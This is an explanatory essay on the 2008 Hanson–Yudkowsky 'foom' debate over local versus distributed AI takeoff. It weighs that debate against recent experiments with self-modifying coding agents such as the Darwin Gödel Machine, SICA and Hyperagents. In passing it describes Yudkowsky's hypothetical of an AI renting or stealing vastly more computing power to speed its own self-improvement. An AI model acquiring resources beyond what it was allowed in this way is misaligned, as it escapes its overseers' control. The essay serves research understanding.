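# What self-modifying AI systems show about the 2008 foom debate

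## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

The AI-foom debate was an exchange of blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They disagreed about what happens once AI systems can improve AI systems. Yudkowsky thought one system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought that improvement, even if very fast, would spread over many projects that buy from, sell to and copy one another.

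The posts appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. MIRI later published the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

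In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had very little to test their claims on. They drew their evidence from toolmakers, hominid brains and a couple of old AI programs. Since then, engineers have built AI agents that rewrite parts of their own software and models that produce some of their own training material, so experiments can now test parts of the dispute.

"Foom" is a very fast rise in an AI's capability, driven by the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky used the word for a rise that would take weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and would leave the AI far smarter than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later essay that scores the two men's predictions, likewise defines foom as both rapid and localized. Speed and locality are separate claims, though. In a local takeoff, one system or project gains so much from its own improvements that it outruns everyone else combined.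 In a distributed takeoff, improvement spreads over many projects that trade, copy and build on each other's work, and it may come quickly or slowly. Recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one, could in principle drive either kind of takeoff.

A language model is a program that produces text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An agent is a system that can work through a task over many steps. It consists of a base model, which is a trained language model, and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the base model. In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured an AI that could change any of its source code. In partial self-modification, a system changes only some of its own parts, such as its scaffold or its fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training), while the rest stays fixed or comes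 from outside. Self-training means updating a model's weights on tasks, data or rewards that the model itself produced.

### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with *Fund UberTool?*, in which he put a question to an imaginary venture capitalist. He observed that tools help people make other tools, and that sometimes the help runs in a circle, where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, but such bursts usually run out. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

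Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool Corp, that plans to push a set of mutually helpful tools through a burst of improvement. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stay hidden until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

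The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build this sort of rapidly improving tool set. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team had a head start on a better way of working, but it did not overrun the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few key ones, and that small insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If UberTool is not credible, he asked, why is a small team of AI minds, or a single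 one, any more credible?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by pointing to a property he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns back into its own input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Better tools gave Engelbart's engineers better screens and documents but did not change their brains.

### Feeding the output back into the improver

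Yudkowsky spelled the argument out on 1 December in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. A programmer writing a chess program draws on knowledge of chess, general methods for solving programming problems, and neural circuitry built by natural selection. Writing a better chess program doesn't change that circuitry. A sufficiently capable AI could treat writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories like any other programming task. But if its own memory uses the old algorithm, it can substitute the new one and so change itself before its next task. Yudkowsky dismissed the reply that humanity has been improving itself all along. He argued that farming supported more thinkers and science gave them better methods, but neither redesigned the brain.

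Yudkowsky also argued from history that natural selection, a roughly constant force, produced brains that improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains have been roughly constant for the last ten thousand years or so, and they produced knowledge and technology that grew exponentially or a little faster. He saw no sign in either case that progress slowed as the problem got harder. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not need vastly longer for each further step. Since a constant improver already gets exponential results, he asked what to expect when those results are used to improve the improver itself.

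Hanson doubted the premise, replying that a fourfold difference in brain size is far from enough to show that natural selection had escaped diminishing returns. He seems right on this narrow point, because brain volume is a product of selection and is weak evidence of how much selection it took. Yudkowsky also relied on the modest number of genes that separate the two species, but he conceded that he didn't know that field well enough to say whether anyone had checked this.

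Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving system should either stall or improve explosively. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". An optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) stalls quickly. It can process its own code once and gain perhaps 50% in speed, but it never gains anything again. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, modified some of its own rules for finding rules, worked noticeably better, made a few more changes, and then stalled. Both programs started weak and had few improvements available.

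Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), posted the next day, describes extra hardware as one thing that could move a stalled AI to rapid self-improvement. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need another fifty years to make its planned changes to itself, which is effectively a stall. It then rents or steals ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement to its code would run on all the new machines at once.

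The other candidate is insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He expected the sharpest jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. The AI might reach that point through a cascade of self-improvements that had started at a more primitive level. Human programmers would have to make the improvements at first, since a newly built AI left to improve itself would stall almost immediately. They would have to continue until the AI's own improvements were large enough to lead to further ones.

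### The growth equation

Yudkowsky illustrated feedback with a bond. An owner who spends the interest each year receives a total that grows in a straight line, y = m·t. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets dy/dt = m·y, which is compound growth. A more general version lets the strength of the feedback vary:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here I is capability, t is time, c is a constant that sets the pace, and r is an exponent that sets how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. Economists have long used equations of this form to model technological growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how growth depends on r. If r is 0, there is no feedback and capability rises in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, capability grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, and each doubling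 takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the curve approaches a vertical line.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and c is 1 per year. The doublings then take this long, in months:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
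| From 1 to 2 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| From 2 to 4 | 14.1 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| From 4 to 8 | 19.9 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| From 8 to 16 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 0.75 |
| Total, from 1 to 16 | 72.0 | 33.3 | 11.25 |

In the last column, the infinitely many doublings after 16 all fit into the remaining three-quarters of a month. People who use such models expect growth to hit some limit before it becomes infinite, and they care about how far up the curve the equation holds.

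*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a correction for the time each round of improvement takes in a real system, where an AI has to design a change, make it, and start working with the result. The paper calls this the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, the growth curve can never become vertical, however much each round adds, though growth can still be faster than exponential. The paper's list of possible feedback loops includes an AI fine-tuning its own weights and an AI modifying its own harness (another word for scaffold), as well as slower loops such as designing better chips. How explosive a loop can get depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

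There is also no agreed unit for intelligence, I, and r depends on the unit used. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs improved exponentially. Benchmark scores that level off therefore cannot determine r on their own. They can show that a particular system stopped improving on a particular test, which is a narrower finding but often still useful.

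Yudkowsky did not believe that mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, because there would be too many jumps and bottlenecks, and feedback would magnify each of them. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* asked how, if no quantitative prediction is possible, he could say that the process would take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the target it would have to hit. That reply is fair if the target is small, but the equation doesn't establish that, because c can take any value, and an exponent near 1 with a middling c produces years of growth slow enough to watch. The keyhole argument then rests on the idea that human timescales are a thin slice of all possible timescales, so a process that owes nothing to human brains would be unlikely to land on them. Another commenter pointed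 out that an AI is tied to human timescales at the start, since people build it and supply its parts, and this seems to weaken the argument, at least for the early years.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to frame the question better. He called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by using its thinking ability to improve itself. He compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of further neutrons that one neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own,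 output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate of a feedback loop therefore depends on its delay as much as on its strength.

He then sketched three futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1: each further gain costs exponentially more work, and self-improving AI peters out. In the "intelligence combustion", k sits slightly above 1, AI gradually takes over the world's mental work, and the economy grows much faster without any single AI contributing more than a sliver of the total. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the first system to reach sustainable returns races away. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion story to Hanson, adding that Hanson had not confirmed it. (The k here is a cousin of r and not the same number. A constant k above 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, whereas r above 1 means that the growth rate itself keeps rising.)

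Yudkowsky posed the question about k both for one AI and for a whole population of AIs. Either could in principle pass the threshold, so this doesn't yet settle whether growth would be local. Strong feedback does, however, widen a lead. Suppose two projects follow the equation with c at 1 per year and share nothing, and one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1.0. With r at 0.5, the leader's 10% margin shrinks to about 2.5% after six years. With r at 1, it stays at 10%. With r at 2, the leader reaches 110 after nine-tenths of a year, while the follower reaches 10. These results all depend on the projects sharing nothing, an assumption Hanson rejected.

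### Content, small tools and leaks

In *Wrapping Up*, on 7 December, Hanson wrote that the "real sticking point" was locality. He had little objection on speed, and allowed that historical trends might point to a transition some time in the next century, lasting several years, to world growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He did find Yudkowsky's growth mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that a model of any two things that speed each other up will predict infinite growth if it leaves out diminishing returns and all other factors. Real economies have dozens of factors that feed one another, and their total growth is usually exponential.

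Hanson divided an AI system into architecture, its most important and least modular features, and content, its many small modular ones. If progress comes mainly from architecture, one team with a brilliant design might get far ahead of the others. But that is hard to imagine if progress comes mainly from accumulating content and most developers follow common standards, even though the whole AI sector could still grow very quickly.

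Hanson's example was Cyc, Lenat's long-running effort to build a huge store of common-sense knowledge for computers. Lenat, who had also created Eurisko, had concluded that content was the bottleneck, and Hanson thought someone with that record deserved a hearing. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was worthless as a route to AI because its entries were labels that the program did not understand. He said he would not fear it even on a computer the size of a moon. Hanson then explained that by content he meant anything within an architecture that helps a system direct its attention well, including what human babies inherit, and not chiefly facts like the capital of France. This is a much better idea than a very large encyclopaedia, but it is also much broader. It would presumably include the weights of a trained language model, although no one in the exchange was discussing such models.

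Hanson tested the case for architecture with a rough calculation. He imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and gave it just enough extra power to find the next. Together they would multiply effectiveness by about a million. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough for an unnoticed AI to overtake the world, so foom would require many more insights, or much larger ones. In AI research, he saw a few architectural ideas endlessly recycled. In a February 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. He argued that a city works because people got a great many details right, and that no one expects a theoretical insight to suddenly produce a city far better than the rest.

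Yudkowsky agreed that this was the right thing to argue about. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, he described wearing himself out on a walk while asking why he believed that AI can be reduced to large insights rather than a mass of details, but he offered no demonstration that it can. He had also remarked that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anybody will find them soon, a distinction that weakens both men's arguments. Hanson's survey of the literature is evidence of how often researchers had found such insights up to 2008, but much weaker evidence of how many exist.

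The rest of Hanson's case was about competition. In *Friendliness Factors*, in mid-November, he listed the factors that decide whether the best of several rival firms wins by a little or a lot. The gap widens when firms have unequal resources, when past wins make further wins easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms need inputs from one another, when information leaks, and when shared standards make the leaked information usable. Farming and industry produced less lopsided outcomes than some earlier transitions, mainly, Hanson thought, because information had become much leakier. Yudkowsky said he agreed with every factor on the list, added several of his own, and suggested that the post should have had "Local vs. Global Takeoff" in its title. The two still disagreed about how much each factor would matter.

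### Can AIs trade improvements?

The most concrete exchange was about whether AI systems could pass improvements to each other at all. Yudkowsky argued on 3 December, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, that mostly they could not. A programmer writing a new AI at the time could get raw data, such as a database of chess games, but could not buy finished mental content and plug it in. He argued that if two AIs saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concepts about it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages, even if both ran the same source code. Different architectures would make the barrier larger, and it would apply to code changes as well as knowledge. An AI could rewrite its own source much more easily than it could sell the rewrite to an AI with very different source. He concluded that if takeoff began among incompatible AI projects like those of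 2008, self-improvements would stay where they arose.

He allowed some exceptions. Copies within one family of AIs, designed to trade with each other, might be able to share content. Abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm for a common subtask, would be easier to share, though he noted that only a few algorithms had ever come into general use. And systems able to understand and install each other's algorithms would already be capable of AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

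Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded freely and improved as a group, humans could not install the improvements and would be left behind just as surely as if one AI had pulled ahead. That may be true, but it concerns what happens to humans and doesn't support his claim that one AI would outrun all the others.

Hanson replied three days later, in *Shared AI Wins*, that Yudkowsky had mistaken the incompatibility of early AI designs for a lasting feature of AI. He argued that new technologies nearly always start with many incompatible designs. Once people build and sell working versions, they converge on a layout that later seems obvious, and those who insist on unusual standards are marginalized. AI visionaries' designs were incompatible because visionaries made them, whereas commercial software developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. Hanson called it "pure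 fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he expected loners who start from scratch to lose to groups that share enough to build up content together.

That reply contains two predictions, and either could be right without the other. The first is that AI designs will converge until the same improvement works in more than one system. The second is that AI needs a large inheritance of human content, and that a good learning method and data are not enough.

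### Four differences open to test

Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote before language-model agents existed, so some of the expectations below are theirs and others are inferences from their arguments.

One disagreement was over whether gains compound inside one system. Yudkowsky said that weak systems stall and sufficiently capable ones accelerate. He said it would count against his view if an AI lifted itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopped. Hanson said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out, and that a real foom would need a loop far stronger than the forces damping it. For present agents with partial self-modification, both views imply some early gains followed by a plateau, so a plateau in such an agent is weak evidence for either man. Gains that kept growing from round to round in a system cut off from outside help would be stronger evidence for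 Yudkowsky. Long, moderate compounding would be stronger evidence for Hanson, since Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely.

Their stated views are further apart on whether improvements carry over to other systems. Yudkowsky expected differences in design to block most trade in improvements, while Hanson expected standards to make such trade normal. The modern version of the question is cross-model transfer, or whether an improvement found with one base model also raises performance with another. By inference, a change to a scaffold should lose most of its value under a new base model if Yudkowsky was right, and keep most of it if Hanson was right. Transfer is harder to interpret if today's base models are similar in design, because it then falls partly within the exceptions Yudkowsky allowed.

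Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of an AI's improvement would come from outside it. Yudkowsky said that programmers would drive the improvement until an AI could make large improvements to itself, after which its growth would be mostly internal. Hanson said that any AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and in his account of Engelbart, most useful improvements come from a wide community. Hanson's view suggests that a self-modifying agent's results will depend heavily on a base model, data and labour that it did not produce. Yudkowsky's view is compatible with the same dependence now, but it implies that the outside share should fall as systems become more capable, so the trend in that share distinguishes the two views better than its level at any one date.

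Even if an improvement would work in a rival's system, its finder may keep it secret. Spillover is the part of an improvement's benefit that reaches parties other than its finder. Yudkowsky stated that improvements, and the compound interest on them, would probably stay local. Hanson stated that leaks and shared sources would limit inequality between developers, though his own list of factors includes legal barriers that could prevent sharing. Neither put a number on the lag, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, so any number is an inference from their timescales. A rival six months behind has lost if the leader's takeoff lasts a few weeks, but can still compete if the transition lasts several years, as Hanson supposed.

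## Do the gains of agents that rewrite their own code compound?

Eurisko improved a few of its own rules and then stalled. Since 2025, several research groups have built language-model agents that try something similar on a larger scale. Each agent edits the code of its own scaffold, and the edited version makes further edits. Most of these agents are designed for programming because a scaffold is itself a program, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself.

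Gains compound in a weak sense if an improved agent finds further improvements that the original agent would have missed, and in a strong sense if later rounds of improvement add more than earlier ones. A takeoff like the one Yudkowsky described requires strong compounding. The experiments so far give fairly good evidence of weak compounding and almost none of strong compounding.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

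In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with trial and error.

Their system, the DGM, starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. The agent has two tools, a terminal for running commands and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, does the self-editing. The DGM keeps an archive of working agents and repeats this cycle 80 times:

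1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that have high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the parent's code and the official tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The edited copy, or child, attempts ten benchmark tasks, then fifty more if it does well enough. The strongest agents attempt up to 200.
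5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

In step 2 of the published runs, an outside model, o1, followed a fixed prompt to choose the direction of every change, so the agent didn't choose what to improve about itself. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because they thought it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing its own failures.

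The parent-selection rule gives each agent a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. If neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks gets a weight of 0.5 and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05, so the DGM is roughly ten times less likely to pick the weaker agent. Once the better agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1. Weak agents therefore keep a small chance of producing descendants.

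The DGM can change its agents' tools, prompts and workflow, but not the selection rule, the rule for joining the archive, the benchmark or the base model, which Zhang and colleagues fixed in advance.

### How far it got

The DGM was run on two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real Python project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages, and the agent usually writes each solution from scratch in a single file.

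Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested two agents on all of Polyglot, and the starting agent scored 14.2% while the best final agent scored 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Its best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

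Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The agent gained an editor that could show selected lines and replace specific text. It also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. This presumably raises the score partly by using more computing power per task, which improves performance but does not obviously make the agent better at improving itself.

### The test of compounding

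To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or altered.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the newest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

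The most direct test of compounding is a version of the DGM in which the starting agent makes every edit. This version still has an archive, and its agents still get better at the benchmark, but the improved agents never do any editing. The full DGM gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on Polyglot, which is 11 and 10 points more than this version gained. Roughly 60% of the improvement therefore came without better agents making better edits.

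Part of the remaining gain came from wasting fewer attempts. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. Over 80 iterations, that is about 41 usable agents instead of 26. This is compounding in the weak sense, because improved agents were better at producing working successors. But gains of this kind are limited, since a success rate of 51.3% can't double. Gains from better edits could in principle continue for longer, although o1 was still choosing what to edit.

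When the starting agent made every edit, scores rose early and then quickly levelled off, while the full DGM kept finding improvements and reached a higher level. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes this in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* as self-modification speeding up the system's own learning. That is fair as a comparison with the fixed editor, but it doesn't show that the DGM's own progress got faster over time. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve at all.

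The difference is probably not luck. A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of tasks alone, so an 11-point gap is sizeable. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the 28.0% scored by the version with a fixed editor. But they report no repeats of the fixed-editor version, and no repeats of any version on SWE-bench Verified.

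The version of the DGM without an archive is in some ways the closest to the 2008 picture of a single AI repeatedly rewriting itself. Each agent rewrites its own code, and the new agent replaces the old one as long as it can still edit code. This version gained 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on Polyglot. A bad edit can also compound, because it leaves a less capable agent to repair the damage. The full DGM can instead go back to an older agent in its archive.

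The version that improves itself but always builds on the best agent so far scored lower than the full system, and about the same as the version with a full archive and a fixed editor. On these figures, the human-written rule for choosing parents contributed about as much as self-improvement did.

### Fifteen iterations, one by one

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports the score of every version of its agent, SICA, which makes the shape of its progress easier to judge. The best version so far looks through the record of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and writes it, without a separate model to diagnose failures. The best version is the one with the highest rating, which is based half on benchmark score, a quarter on dollar cost per problem and a quarter on time taken.

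The run lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, with several setbacks. It fell from 38% to 27% between iterations 4 and 8, and from 44% to 27% at iteration 13, one iteration before the peak. The best score so far improved as follows:

| Iterations | Best score at start and end | Points gained | Odds of success multiplied by |
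|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 17% to 38% | 21 | 3.0 |
| 5 to 10 | 38% to 47% | 9 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 15 | 47% to 53% | 6 | 1.3 |

The last column uses odds, the number of successes per failure, because percentages have less room to rise as they approach 100. Progress slowed on both measures, with no sign of acceleration. This isn't conclusive, since a score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of a series of noisy scores tends to flatten with time anyway.

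The starting score was also unusually low. Robeyns and colleagues stopped the agent after five minutes on each problem, and they attribute much of the early improvement to faster and cheaper file editing. An agent with more time might have had less to gain. But the average cost per problem, across all the benchmarks in the run, fell from $1.91 to $1.70, so SICA's gains didn't come from using more computing power on each problem.

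SICA improved much less on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, new components made little difference. OpenAI's o3-mini, which handled the reasoning inside SICA, scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components interrupted the model's own reasoning.

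The agent also had trouble coming up with good new ideas. Its later ideas were often variations on its early ones, so a poor start could lower the quality of everything that followed. This fits Hanson's account of tools, in which a few key insights achieve little without many smaller ones from elsewhere. However, this evidence comes from one short run with a base model from 2024.

### A good agent may be a poor ancestor

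The DGM's selection rule assumes that a high-scoring agent is usually a good parent. The SWE-bench run gives some reason to doubt this. Two ancestors of the final winner, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to reach new highs.

Wenyi Wang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) designed their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) around the idea that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its later descendants will do. Their measure, clade-level metaproductivity, instead combines the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and everything descended from it.

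Suppose agent A solves 5 of its 10 test tasks and its children solve 8 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 24 of 40. The DGM would favour A for its higher individual score. Counting each agent together with its children (its clade), A has solved 26% of tasks and B 56%, so the HGM would usually build on B.

The HGM chooses which agent to build on partly at random. For each agent, it draws a number from a probability distribution centred near the success rate of the agent's clade, then builds on the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for clades with few test results, so the HGM sometimes builds on their agents and gathers more evidence about them. It also tests agents one task at a time, which lets it run more of its tests on promising ones.

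*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a proof by Wang and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of their measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. But a real system can only estimate that value from descendants it has already built and tested, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the measure an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal.

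If the HGM's premise is right and an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform, then skill at programming tasks is partly separate from skill at producing better programmers. An agent's score could then rise while its ability to produce better programmers stays the same, which complicates simple accounts of recursive self-improvement.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to base each edit on better evidence. The DGM and the HGM normally base an edit on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also compare two agents from different lines on the same task, so that one can adopt an approach that worked for the other.

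Liu and colleagues gave the HGM and the MGM the same starting agent, the same base model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 new agents. The starting agent scored 68.3% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After more than 90 hours on eight high-end processors, the HGM reached 73.3% (three more tasks) and the MGM reached 78.3% (six more). The difference was larger on a Polyglot subset, where both started at 50.8% and the HGM reached 77.9%, compared with 93.2% for the MGM.

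The MGM seems to have found better edits on Polyglot, but Liu and colleagues' explanation of its advantage doesn't involve compounding. In their mathematical model, the chance that an edit fixes a real defect is the share of suspected defects that are real, multiplied by a constant for repair skill. Comparing attempts raises that share by giving the agent better evidence about which defects are real, but the constant doesn't rise as the agent improves.

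### Editing the editing procedure

In the DGM, an agent could become better at carrying out o1's proposals, but it could not improve how o1 made them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the tasks and the other modifies the program, including its own instructions and code. Jenny Zhang, the first author, also co-led the DGM work.

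This is closer to recursive self-improvement as Yudkowsky described it, and it produced the best evidence so far that the improver itself can improve. Hyperagents added a lasting memory to their own procedure and a way to track how well earlier versions had performed. Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading Olympiad-level mathematics, where they were still good at producing better agents. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, the part that makes modifications accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

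That result partly addresses the concern raised by the HGM paper, because the researchers measured skill at improving agents directly instead of inferring it from task scores. They also found that gains from one setting could add to those from further self-improvement in another.

On Polyglot, however, hyperagents gained only about as much as the DGM. Matching the DGM with a general procedure is an achievement, because the DGM's designers had tailored its procedure to coding. But if having a fixed procedure had been the main limit on the DGM's coding gains, an editable one should have done better. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and they point to the fixed base models, tasks and evaluation rules. They also fixed the parent-selection rule in their main experiments.

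### A large first step

The clearest plateau appears in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026), which tested whether an agent could improve itself without benchmark scores to guide it. In its method, ELITE, the current agent proposes seven changes to itself and writes each one separately. It then reads the results, works out which changes fit together, and combines them in a single successor. Fixed checks confirm that the successor runs and can use its tools, but no task score affects which changes the agent keeps.

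The team compared ELITE with the DGM and the HGM, using the same starting agent and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and the HGM guided their search with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. These are averages over three runs, except that the costs and times for the DGM and the HGM come from one run each:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts used in search | Hours | Cost |
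|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The three methods search in very different ways, yet they ended within 3 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro, probably because they shared a starting agent and a base model, and a better scaffold could add only a limited amount. A variant that tested the seven children and kept the best one reached 91.7%, so the limit isn't a hard one.

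Ren and colleagues also traced one ELITE run through ten generations, scoring each version afterwards. The first accepted update took the agent from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted updates, two of which made it worse, added only 5.0 points in total.

At that first update, the starting agent wrote seven separate changes. Six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, and the seventh broke something and scored 3.3%. Any one of the six was enough to capture most of the gain, so the starting scaffold probably had an obvious weakness that many different edits could fix. Most of the run's improvement therefore happened before any improved agent had made an edit.

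The first gain was smaller in a run that started with an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The first accepted update raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 73.3%, and the score reached 80.0% after the third update and 83.3% after the sixth. Progress was more even in this run, perhaps because engineers had already fixed the scaffold's obvious problems. But the whole gain was seven tasks out of 60 in a single run.

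### How far to trust the scores

The DGM used the same tasks to choose its agents and to report most of its results, so an agent could score well because it suited those particular tasks or was just lucky on them. On Polyglot, for example, the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks alone was presumably a little smaller still.

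Ren and colleagues found a much bigger loss. In their experiments, the DGM gained 26.7 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided it but did slightly worse than the starting agent on both other benchmarks. The HGM gained about 1 point on each of those two. In the original DGM experiments, however, the agent that developed on SWE-bench Verified raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the agent that developed on Polyglot. One possible explanation is that a crude scaffold held back 2024 models on nearly every task, so fixing it helped everywhere, while a newer model needed less of that general help. Ren and colleagues were also comparing rival systems with their own method, and their DGM runs were short. The rate and duration they report imply about 25 self-modifications, compared with 80 in the original.

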